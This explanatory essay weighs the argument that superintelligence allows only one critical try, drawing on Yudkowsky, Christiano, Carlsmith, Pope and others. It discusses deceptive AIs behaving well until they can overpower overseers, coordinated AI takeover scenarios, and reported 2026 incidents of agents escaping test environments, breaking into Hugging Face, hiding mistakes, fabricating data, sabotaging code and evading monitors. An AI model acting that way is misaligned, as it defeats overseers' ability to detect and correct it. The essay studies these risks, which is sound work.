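Yudkowsky's example is chess. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because the opponent's free choices would disrupt the machine's calculations. In 1950, Claude Shannon described in passing how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly. It took another 47 years for a computer to beat the world champion, but during that time people were looking for faster methods, no longer wondering whether it was possible. Yudkowsky thinks most alignment problems are still where chess was in Poe's time, when nobody knew how to solve it even with unlimited computing power.

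The problem of preserving goals shows what he means. A program that plays noughts and crosses could check a proposed successor by running it through every possible game. But this check works only if the program can simulate the successor completely, so the successor can never be much cleverer than the program. Anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player would play equally well, so a weaker player can predict only that the stronger one will probably win. A self-improving agent would need similar grounds for trusting a successor whose individual decisions it could not foresee.

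MIRI's researchers tried to set this up in formal logic and ran into a theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb. The agent wants a general assurance about each action: if my successor can prove the action safe, then it is safe. Suppose both use the same system of mathematics. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove

"if S is provable, then S is true"

only if it can already prove S. The agent could therefore get this assurance only for actions it could already prove safe by itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better successor. In later work, researchers showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities with an error as small as they like. That is progress on a related problem, though still far from a working AI.

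In the case of gravity, the unrealistic problem was a good one to start with. Newton imagined a cannon on a mountaintop firing a ball into orbit, and understanding the ball's motion went a long way towards understanding the Moon's. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ball is, so the Earth's gravity is about 3,600 times weaker there. The Moon should therefore fall 1.4 millimetres in the first second, compared with 4.9 metres for the ball, and this matches its actual orbit.

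But we choose that example knowing how it turned out. Soares points out that early researchers might equally have spent their time on the aether or Aristotle's physics, with no obvious sign that these were dead ends. Beth also admits that the cannonball may turn out not to matter.

### The argument in five steps

The argument behind the essay and the dialogue has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence will operate under conditions unlike those of safe experiments.
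2. A serious failure there cannot be undone.
3. Aiming a superintelligence needs concepts that trial and error on weaker systems will not supply.
4. Researchers can find such concepts beforehand, starting from idealised problems.
5. They should therefore find them before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky spends most of the dialogue on premises 3 and 4. Alfonso's proposals show how someone can know a lot about aircraft and still lack the ideas needed to reach the Moon, and Beth explains at length why she starts with cannonballs.

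Premise 1 gets only a few lines. Beth suspects that the air gets calmer higher up and that steering fins stop working there, but she puts off explaining why. Readers supply the explanation themselves, because they know space has no air.

The dialogue contains no argument for premise 2. If a rocket misses the Moon, its builders lose a rocket, and they can build another. Readers noticed the omission in 2018, and one wrote an extra exchange in which the first rocket to fly high enough and miss would destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun.

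The omission matters because premise 3 is much less worrying without premise 2. If people could survive several failures with superintelligence itself, they could learn from those failures what weaker systems had not taught them, as Alfonso's engineers could from their misses.

Yudkowsky had given reasons for premises 1 and 3 in his 2016 talk. He imagined programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then considers altering people's brains so that they produce natural opiates, which the penalty does not cover. By now it understands that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it.

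Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. However many you draw from one barrel, you learn nothing reliable about the balls in another, and an AI that has become smarter is like a new barrel. The story shows how a series of successful tests and repairs could end in disaster. He does not offer it as the most likely outcome, and it does not show how often such a series would end that way.

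The dialogue is also weak evidence for premise 4. Readers know that calculus and a theory of gravity could be discovered, and that both are fairly compact. Nobody knows whether a similar theory of agents exists, and critics doubt that aiming an AI resembles aiming a rocket closely enough to need one. People who defended the dialogue in 2018 said that Yudkowsky was trying to clarify his view there, not prove it.

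If premise 4 is false, the first three premises are still a reason not to build a superintelligence, but they give little reason to expect that research like MIRI's would make one safe.

### What the argument does not claim

Alfonso accuses Beth of wanting the comfort of mathematical certainty. She replies that no theorem could make her comfortable about a rocket. She says that a proof that a design would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum might let engineers add steering jets and have some chance of success in practice. She wants to raise the chance of success from about 0% to something better, not from 99% to 100%.

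Beth would give a plan that seemed thoroughly understood perhaps an 85% chance of success under the best conditions. The early space programmes had the right celestial mechanics but did far worse, mostly because their equipment failed. Her figure therefore makes sense only as an estimate for a mission whose hardware works.

She also expects the pilot to steer. Nobody can predict every gust of wind during a launch, and she doesn't want to calculate the rocket's position at every moment. She argues that steering can correct small errors in the course but may not correct large ones. Mariner 4's small motor was enough only because the launch had put the craft close to the right path.

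Beth also doesn't think that engineers can derive a whole rocket from equations, since its shape and plumbing are too complicated. Soares likewise wrote that "we don't need a perfect understanding of gravity" to visit the Moon, and that it would be wrong to halt a space programme until physicists had reconciled gravity with quantum mechanics. He also mentioned space elevators to make the point that MIRI's approach might not be the only one.

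### Probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its tenth chapter compares AI with three real fields. The chapter's online supplement, *A Cursed Problem*, defines the challenge as reliably getting useful work from a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe.

The two men divide the future into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. An online discussion titled *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces their explanation, in which you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. In the same way, an AI that could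 really seize power would face a choice that no weaker AI had faced. This is premise 1, though critics dispute that the change would be so abrupt.

The book also supplies the premise missing from the dialogue. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They add that any clever scheme for getting two shots has to work the first time.

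Space probes illustrate both premises. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that defects in a probe often appear only after launch, just as a dangerous flaw in a superintelligence might appear only after it had done great damage. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2016. Engineers can design a probe to accept new software, but they lose the probe if a fault stops it from receiving any, as happened with the Viking 1 lander in 1982. But NASA launched Mariner 4 soon after losing Mariner 3, so the comparison fits losing one spacecraft much better than losing any chance to try again.

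Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear reactors, a comparison absent from the 2016 talk, to show how a self-reinforcing process with little room for error can become too fast for its operators to control. According to *Book Review*, they stress the fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications in the Chernobyl accident. They fear that a fairly small change could let a superintelligence escape its containment just as quickly.

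Fermi's team worked safely near such a threshold in 1942 because they could calculate and measure how close the reactor was to it. Nobody can do this for AI. The reactor is therefore a good example of what a theory of AI would provide, though it does not show that AI has a similar threshold.

Ordinary testing is not enough in computer security because, as with ciphers, an attacker is looking for the one case that the designers missed. With a superintelligence, the attacker could be the system itself. In his 2016 talk, however, Yudkowsky says that an AI that works as intended is not an adversary, and that the safeguards matter if something has already gone wrong. The comparison with computer security supports premise 3 best, because a system that has passed every test its builders thought of may still fail against a cleverer opponent.

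### The limits the authors accept

In another part of the supplement, *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their analogies "only apply in narrow ways". They say alignment could be easier than nuclear engineering in one respect, because people who fully understood how to design an AI could choose a great deal about how it thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. They add that no one is anywhere near that level of understanding.

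Yudkowsky and Soares then list ways in which superintelligence looks harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Bombs do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans. Engineers can also calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, though they badly miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo. People survived that mistake and learned from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of an exploding power plant.

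Kraus objects that this list is just another analogy, and that analogies supporting the opposite conclusion are easy to find. For example, nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while AI has so far developed largely through fairly harmless chat assistants. The comparisons do show that engineering problems with these features exist and are difficult. Determining whether superintelligence has the same features requires evidence about AI as well as history.

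### From more research to a ban

The argument's conclusion has changed more than its premises. In 2015 Soares thought smarter-than-human AI might be many decades away and asked for more alignment researchers. By 2025 he and Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity was nowhere near having the knowledge and skill to align a superintelligence, and that no one should be allowed to try.

They called for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, with international observers monitoring the computers that could train or run it. They suggested, as a cautious starting point, making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without such monitoring. *Book Review* endorses most of their reasoning but adds "probably" before "dies" in the book's title. It does not back a ban now, but recommends that governments prepare the means to agree on and enforce one in case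 it is needed.

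## Whether powerful AI allows only one serious attempt

Yudkowsky's case for a halt depends heavily on premises 1 and 2: that a superintelligence will operate under conditions unlike those of safe experiments, and that nobody can undo a serious failure there. He does not claim that alignment is impossible in itself. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he did not claim that any of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to solve with 100 years and unlimited retries. He defended the two premises in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), which drew more than a hundred comments, many from people who work on AI safety.

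### Three historical failures

The essay starts with the Viking 1 lander, which controllers lost when a software update cut its link to Earth. Controllers could use that link to fix many faults, but not a fault in the link itself. Yudkowsky compares the link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up without making it weightless. With AI, the equivalent is people's ability to shut a system down or retrain it, and a misaligned system might interfere with that first.

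Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer as an example of novelty. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on the ground reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. He thinks the probe would not have come close to succeeding without that knowledge. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict which new ones would.

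His third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, giving them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to defeat France. France could survive losing individual battles, but it had only one try at the war as a whole. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this difference when they point out that many mistakes with AI will be harmless. He also denies that gradual change is necessarily safe, because the German battalions crossed the border one after another and France still could not rebuild its defences between the first and the second.

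Some readers disputed the history, writing that France had built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army would meet it, and that this part of the plan worked. Another reader pointed out that the German plan was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely, because the odds also depend on how hard the task is and how closely the practice resembled it.

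### Why a safe test may mislead

Yudkowsky argues that whatever makes a test of an AI safe may be the difference that matters between the test and the real attempt. People can survive an experiment on an AI if it cannot overpower them. An AI that reasons well will know this, so it has a motive to behave well, whatever its goals, until it can overpower them.

A rope swing can be tested safely with a sandbag because nobody minds if the sandbag falls, and the rope behaves the same whether or not anyone cares about the load. In the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described a spaceflight problem comparable to AI's. A space capsule's software would contain a variable that was always 1 in tests and became 0 only with astronauts aboard. Other parts of the program would depend on that variable, and nobody could read the code.

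How much a test reveals depends on how often a deceptive AI would pass it. Suppose half of the AIs that a training method produces are well-meaning and always pass, while the other half are deceptive and pass with probability s. Then

P(well-meaning | passed) = 1/(1 + s)

If s is 0.1, an AI that passes is 91% likely to be well-meaning. If s is 0.99, the likelihood is 50.3%, so the test is nearly worthless. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to expect s to rise as AIs become more capable. He does not show how high s will be for the first dangerous AI, or what share of AIs will be deceptive.

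### Learning from failures people survive

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, replied to *AGI Ruin* soon after it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects people to learn a lot. For example, researchers can study how an AI might fake good behaviour before any AI can do so dangerously. If they fail to solve that problem, later ones hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can study the rest.

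Christiano also doubts that the change in conditions will be as abrupt as premise 1 suggests. Developers keep training their systems as they become more capable, so they don't have to apply a method developed on weak AI directly to superintelligence. He thinks an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities for long, because training rewards impressive results. He expects AIs to become useful for alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous, though he grants that this doesn't guarantee a solution.

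Christiano concedes that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, and that with alignment those failures may come too late, because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the scientific side much less.

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, commented under Christiano's post that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn.

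In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes having only one try from being likely to fail. If you drink from a new bottle of water and it is poisoned, you cannot learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that you needn't worry. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as a complex task that people got right the first time, by practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The first crewed landing did succeed, but the practice included many failures by robotic craft. He thinks the central worry is that AI may not allow such practice, particularly if AIs work against the tests.

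### When a failure becomes permanent

One commenter asked whether every threat of extinction would count as having only one try. If so, the phrase adds nothing. Others replied that a deadline is different from a critical try. If a spacecraft fails to deflect a distant asteroid, people can send another while there is still time. Releasing a superintelligence is a critical try because the AI could prevent a second one.

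Premise 2 is therefore about power as much as intelligence. Carlsmith places the critical try at the first point where AIs could disempower humanity if they chose to, and distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Who could disempower people | What a disaster would take | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for preventing this |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Possible if the rest of the world stays powerful enough |
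| Several AIs together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs separately, within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because cutting off their communication is not enough |
| Several AIs separately, over a long time | They all seek power at some point in that period | Easier than with a short period, because people have time to correct each case |

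Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. But if they rely on AIs to restrain one another, they may create a group that could take over together. He thinks such a group will probably exist at some point if development continues unabated. There may be no clear moment when this happens, since each new system may be only a little more likely to succeed in taking over than the last.

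Only some kinds of alignment failure are permanent. As another commenter noted, an AI that cheats on its tasks but does not seek power may do damage that people can repair. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a power-seeking superintelligence that nobody can stop, but much weaker for AI failures in general.

### What the two sides disagree about

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, quoted Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris and wrote that they had all attacked a claim Yudkowsky does not make. Another of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the dispute to a conversation in which Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob complains that she is downplaying how sales help to pay it. Alice knows that sales help, and is asking whether they will be enough.

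Several people objected to this account of the critics. Carlsmith had not been describing Yudkowsky's view. Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, had argued that the dangerous situation might not differ from earlier ones in relevant ways. One of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that this was a real disagreement but replied that a single relevant difference would probably be fatal. A commenter who reread *AGI Ruin* thought that Christiano had slightly exaggerated its pessimism about learning beforehand and that Marks had described it accurately.

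Critics mainly replied that the two sides disagree about how much transfers from weaker systems to dangerous ones, and that the essay does not help measure it. Marks restated his view that each level of capability carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and that people can substantially change that chance by preparing with weaker AIs. They can test alignment methods on these AIs, use them for research, and make the world harder to attack. In his view, the benefit depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Marks complained that Yudkowsky lists ways such preparation can fail without addressing the best reasons to expect it to work.

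Yudkowsky replies that the change from a safe AI to a superintelligence is obviously much larger than the change from a vacuum chamber to space. He is probably right that more things will change. But Mariner 4 travelled hundreds of millions of kilometres beyond anything its builders could test, and the law of gravity was the same all the way. The number of differences matters less than whether the AI's behaviour depends on them, and nobody has a theory that settles whether it does.

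His historical cases can't settle the question either, because he chose three failures. Chicago Pile-1, Surveyor 1 and the X-29 all worked on the first attempt. But these successes give optimists little support, since in each case the builders had a theory they could use to identify which safe tests were relevant.

Gradual progress, such as Christiano's continuous training, similarly helps only if what developers learn at each step reduces the risk at the next. One commenter argued by analogy that if people feared a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing a bomb a tenth of the size first would not make the full-sized one safer.

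### More than one critical try

Kokotajlo treats "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. The first flight into orbit is plainly a first try, but flying different astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have already returned safely hardly is. He expects several critical tries during a period in which each generation of AI builds the next. He would guess that people had about a two-thirds chance of success if they had to get through only one. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of getting through both falls to 4/9, or 44%. A 90% chance of getting through five would require about a 98% chance on each.

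If the tries never end, the risk per try has to fall quickly for long-run survival to be possible. Suppose the chances of catastrophe on successive tries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving n tries is then 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below a half. Kokotajlo and Marks expect the tries to end eventually, when AIs can reliably align their own successors.

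Kokotajlo estimates an 80% or 90% chance of failure if companies race each other, with much of that risk coming from competitive pressure. He thinks people could lower the risk with more realistic tests, which would make a dangerous attempt less unfamiliar, and with several layers of backup monitoring, which would make it less critical. Another commenter hoped that tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings could catch a failure before it became permanent. Someone replied that this helps only if the company then stops, and that a company afraid of its rivals would carry on.

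### When drift outruns correction

One commenter proposed treating the problem as one of control instead of single tries, in which a system goes off course faster than its controllers can correct it. Viking 1's controllers lost all ability to correct it. Nobody detected the leak on Mars Observer, so nobody could respond. The French expected the Germans to move more slowly than they did, and their own troops to move faster.

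This restatement is useful because it replaces an argument about what counts as one try with two rates that people could in principle estimate. In the simplest model of feedback, no correction works if the delay is longer than 1/p, where p is the growth rate of the error. If an AI's misbehaviour doubled in severity every four months, the limit would be 5.8 months, so people who took six months to notice and respond could not control it, however strongly they responded.

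Nobody knows whether misalignment grows in this way, or how fast. An AI might also hide its errors or resist correction, which an unstable aircraft does not do. The commenter thought an AI that did so would take the problem beyond ordinary control theory.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents have already failed in ways that people could survive and study. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the attack the following month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

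Anthropic had similar incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies largely blamed small operational mistakes, which had given the agents internet access, and tasks so difficult that the agents cheated.

The incidents support Marks's prediction that deception would appear while AIs were still bad at it. In September OpenAI published six cases from training and evaluation, including attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. People found these attempts and could study them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company will investigate and disclose future cases. Premise 2 is false of today's agents, because people recovered from all of these failures.

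The same incidents show how slow correction can be. OpenAI classed two of the four cases it disclosed in October as critical, but it discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. Insurance Journal (2026) reported indications that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been watching its agents as they went astray. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the incidents were more widespread than people had believed. The same month, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

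Each of Fermi's small test piles gave a value of k, and physicists knew from theory what value would be dangerous. A count of these incidents is not a comparable measurement, because it depends on how many agents are running, what people ask them to do and how closely anyone looks. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times and developers catch 60 cases. If the next model misbehaves as often but hides it better, developers might catch only 10, so the count would fall even though the danger had grown.

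There are signs that this could happen. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its newer model Astra revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that grades incidents by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them, cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe ones.

A ground test of a space probe is a closer comparison, because it can expose many faults in the real machine but leaves out some of the conditions of the flight. None of these agents could have taken over the world, so the incidents do not show what an AI with that ability would do. They also resemble the accidents in nuclear fuel plants, which resulted from ordinary carelessness, caused limited harm and led to better rules. AI companies can learn a lot from such incidents about internet access and monitoring,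 but less about what goals a more capable system would have. One commenter feared that a series of clumsy failures would lead companies to improve their security and leave alignment unsolved.

Developers could get better evidence by predicting how a new model will behave before they test it. They could use their earlier models to forecast how often the new one would cheat, conceal mistakes or exceed its permissions, then publish the forecast with the results. Consistently accurate forecasts would support Christiano's view that lessons carry over from one model to the next, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky's. But even accurate forecasts would cover only models that could not yet take over, and only the misbehaviour that people detected.

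## Whether aiming an AI is like aiming a rocket

Developers who could forecast how often a new model will cheat would still not know how to build one that doesn't. The last two premises of the rocket argument concern how to build such a model. Premise 3 is that developers will not learn this through trial and error on weaker systems, and premise 4 is that researchers can work it out beforehand by starting from idealised problems. Critics have disputed both, mostly by pointing out how an AI differs from a rocket.

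### The Moon is easier to find than human intentions

Everyone agrees where the Moon is, and it is easy to tell when a rocket has missed it. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* compares the set of aligned AIs to the Moon, but says nobody knows how to define that set or look for it. People want different things, change their minds, and leave most of what they mean out of their instructions, so even a complete theory of how AIs behave would not settle what to aim them at. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* goes further and likens the hope for a solution to expecting a single paper on how to have a happy marriage forever.

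Soares anticipated part of this objection in 2015, when he treated choosing a target and hitting it as separate problems. His example was a computer that makes as much diamond as possible, which is a fairly definite target. Yudkowsky uses a similar example, an AI that only has to duplicate a strawberry. If nobody knows how to aim an AI at diamonds or strawberries, the vagueness of human values can't be the whole difficulty. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on many points, doubts that the strawberry task is so hard in principle. But he would start with an AI that had broader goals and then modify it, so his approach depends on getting those goals roughly right.

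Another reply is to choose a larger target. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people avoid a bad AI takeover and can get a significant share of the benefits of superintelligent agents. That does not require anyone to write down everything people value. Similarly, NASA rightly called Surveyor 1 a success even though it landed 14 km from its target.

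Some researchers still need an exact target. Michael Winer works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to predict what an AI will do. His *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists "something to align to" among the requirements of ARC's plan. He means a well-defined mathematical function that scores an AI's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The function can be far too slow to use.

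The objection weakens the comparison with rockets, but it doesn't make theory less necessary. Cryptographers were in a similar position before 1982. They had ciphers and attacks but no satisfactory definition of what encryption should achieve, and they needed theory to supply one. They also found that a definition can leave out something users care about, and a definition of human intentions could leave out far more than a definition of message secrecy.

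### What training can correct

Pope's main objection is that AI systems are not as fragile as rockets. He was writing in 2023, after Yudkowsky had argued on a podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity, and he put the chance at around 5%. He argued that a rocket fails if its builders swap one component for another, whereas developers can often swap components of an AI system without changing how it works. He also pointed out that alignment methods have mostly kept working as developers changed the AI systems they were used on. A reader who shared his doubts added that a rocket would explode if its fuel tanks were twice as large, while a neural network usually still works with twice the training data or at twice the size.

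Another reader answered that the comparison was always about direction. A rocket with twice the intended thrust in one manoeuvre may fly well, but it won't reach the Moon. Likewise, a network that becomes highly capable despite careless changes may pursue the wrong thing.

This reply is right about what Yudkowsky meant, but Pope also has an argument about direction. Yudkowsky often cites evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Pope replies that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for caring about it, and could not select against eating ice cream because there was none. AI developers can reward and penalise the behaviour they care about, and their models learn about human values from human writing.

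Training can therefore steer an AI, but only in response to errors that someone or something measures. NASA's navigators had the same difficulty with Mars Climate Orbiter, because its drift hardly showed in their tracking data.

Suppose a model fails at a task. If it admits this, it scores 0. If it hides the failure, the grader misses the deception with probability q and gives it 1 point, or catches it and deducts c points. On average, hiding the failure scores

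q − (1 − q)c

The average score for deception is positive when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, training discourages deception if the grader misses 30% of cases, since the average score is −0.4. If the grader misses 60%, the average is +0.2, and training encourages deception. Increasing the penalty to 4 points raises the threshold from 50% to 80%, but it also gives the model more reason to hide its failures well.

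Pope's optimism is reasonable as long as graders catch most of what matters, and the evidence from 2026 fits this qualified view. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from May and June, reports that training generalises when it uses varied situations and teaches models why to behave in a certain way, not only what to do. It also reports that models trained on descriptions of monitors learned to evade them, and that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work scored as safer on benchmarks. In July, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. All of these models had received extensive training meant to prevent misbehaviour.

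Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to expect from being wrong. Yudkowsky said that people building a first rocket are bound to be wrong about something, but would be surprised if their mistake made it go twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that someone who has overestimated a difficulty should expect the problem to be easier than they thought. Both can be right, because a design error usually makes the design work worse, but a forecast can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Chicago Pile-1, for instance, went critical sooner than its designers had expected. Pope added that Yudkowsky and many veteran AI researchers had not expected neural networks to work as well as they do.

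Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that easy solutions may exist and still arrive too late. Early neural networks passed signals through an S-shaped function called a sigmoid, whose slope is never more than ¼. Training adjusts the first layer using a signal that passes back through every later layer, so ten sigmoids can shrink it by a factor of more than a million. The function max(x, 0), known as ReLU, has a slope of 1 for any positive input and avoids most of this loss. ReLU is simpler than a sigmoid, but researchers took decades to adopt it, a delay that was safe because networks that trained badly harmed nobody.

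### Whether theory has to come from studying real systems

Tycho's careful measurements of Mars allowed Kepler to discover that its orbit is an ellipse, and Newton built on Kepler's work. Critics of MIRI conclude from this that anyone who wants a theory of AI should study existing AIs.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares writes that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition, failed, and mostly gave up. Engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data instead. He thinks that *interpretability* researchers, who study how these networks work internally, are laying a foundation for a future science of artificial minds.

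In the comments on that essay, one reader said this was like claiming that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. Another participant replied that machine learning is closer to ancient cooking or medicine, because people have a few shallow rules and cannot predict or explain how a particular system does what it does. The Wright brothers, by contrast, had a wind tunnel where they could test why one wing lifted more than another.

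The theory-first alternative is *agent foundations*, the study of what agents are and how they could reason, which includes MIRI's work on goals that survive self-modification. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025), who works in the field, contrasts it with the usual pictures of science and mathematics, and describes it in the subtitle as not really either. In those pictures, scientists look for a theory that explains what they have observed and then test its predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not correspond to anything real.

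One critic compared it to string theory, a branch of physics that mostly concerns energies far beyond any experiment. Another, in a dispute over first-principles thinking, argued that researchers who can hardly imagine a relevant experiment cannot discover that their theory doesn't fit the problem, and so could go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing. A defender answered that the aim is a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A surprising prediction from such a theory about today's models, if confirmed by experiment, would be much better evidence for premise 4 than any analogy.

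A 2026 post on LessWrong offers a different reply, which starts by conceding the critics' point about rockets. In its first story, set in 1666, an asteroid heading for Earth appears in the sky over England. Some scholars study cannonballs and falling stones, while a man named Isaac wants a general theory of throwing. The post agrees that Isaac would be foolish to ignore the cannonballs, because mathematics alone can't show which laws of motion our universe follows. People can find those laws only by watching matter move.

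In the second story, Isaac is thinking about "fluxions", Newton's word for rates of change. He has noticed that hot coffee cools faster than warm coffee and that a pendulum's speed keeps changing as it swings. In modern terms, he is groping towards differential equations:

coffee: dT/dt = −k(T − T₀)

pendulum: d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

T is the coffee's temperature, T₀ is the room's temperature, and k sets how fast the coffee cools. θ is the pendulum's angle, L is its length, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Other people build profitable businesses on coffee and pendulums, and they ask Isaac why he doesn't study coffee. He replies that the fluxions he fears may be of another kind, perhaps in the economy or in people's beliefs, and that coffee may be a small and unusual part of the subject. He would happily study each kind if he had more time. Since he doesn't, he would rather attempt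 a general theory, though he knows he will probably fail.

The story explains better than the rocket analogy why someone might neglect existing AI systems. If superintelligence will work very differently from today's models, facts about those models may not apply to it. There is also a historical precedent for starting with theory, since Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, years before anyone built one.

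But the story makes premise 4 look weaker. In some versions of Isaac's world, fluxions lead to differential equations, in others to nothing, and in others to something that has no general theory. Even if Isaac knew that coffee and pendulums both obey differential equations, he would still have to measure k for his coffee. The case for ignoring coffee also gets weaker the more the dangerous system resembles coffee. If developers build superintelligence by extending today's neural networks, as they are trying to, then studying those networks is much more like studying cannonballs.

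### Fuel, heat shields and everything else

In 2022 a participant in Refine, a training programme at the AI safety company Conjecture, extended the rocket analogy beyond aiming. Even someone who understood celestial mechanics perfectly would need a fuel powerful enough to reach space and stable enough not to explode on the ground. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen early in the twentieth century. Chemists later tried tetranitromethane, which tended to explode and blow off fingers. They also tried fuels that react without a separate oxidiser, but the powerful ones exploded unpredictably.

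Engineers also needed materials that could survive the trip. The post's example is the Space Shuttle, though it never went to the Moon. Its parts had to withstand temperatures from about −155 °C to 1,650 °C, and engineers had to design thousands of curved tiles to fit around hatches and instruments.

None of this contradicts Yudkowsky, who does not think theory is sufficient. It matters more for deciding what to work on. A planner in 1800 who wanted to reach the Moon might have named astronomy and chemistry as useful, but would have had trouble saying which parts of them. The post argues that it would have been a mistake to tell people trying to liquefy gases to work on something more relevant, since rockets later used liquid oxygen. Stopping the astronomers would have been a mistake too. A planner in 1400 would have lacked nearly all the relevant science and should have begun by inventing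 a systematic way to do science.

Some readers complained that they couldn't tell which part of AI corresponded to the fuel or the tiles. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents suggests one candidate, the ordinary engineering that keeps a system under test off the internet, and a correct theory of agency would not have fixed a misconfigured network.

### How to choose a precedent

Spaceflight, criticality, cryptography and flight control are a biased sample, because people choose them as examples of fields where theory mattered. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, decades before scientists established that germs cause disease, and medieval masons, who had no theory of structures, built cathedrals that still stand.

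Suppose theory was indispensable in 10 out of 100 dangerous technologies. Someone could cite four of those ten as examples, and could also cite four if the true number were 90, so the examples don't show how often theory is indispensable. Even four technologies drawn at random would be weak evidence. If all four had needed theory, the true share could still plausibly be as low as 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

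An unbiased sample would start from a list compiled without regard to theory, such as every technology that one country licensed as hazardous over a century. It would have to include failed and abandoned projects. Assessors who didn't know how each project ended would record how much theory its builders had, how many failures they could survive and how well their safe tests predicted performance in real use. No such list could include a failure that ended humanity, so people would still have to judge which milder cases resembled AI.

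Two features matter most in that judgement: whether an intelligent opponent is looking for weaknesses, and whether errors feed on themselves.

| Field | Intelligent opponent? | Do errors feed on themselves? | What theory supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital mechanics | No | No, although a miss gets larger with distance | The path and the corrections to it |
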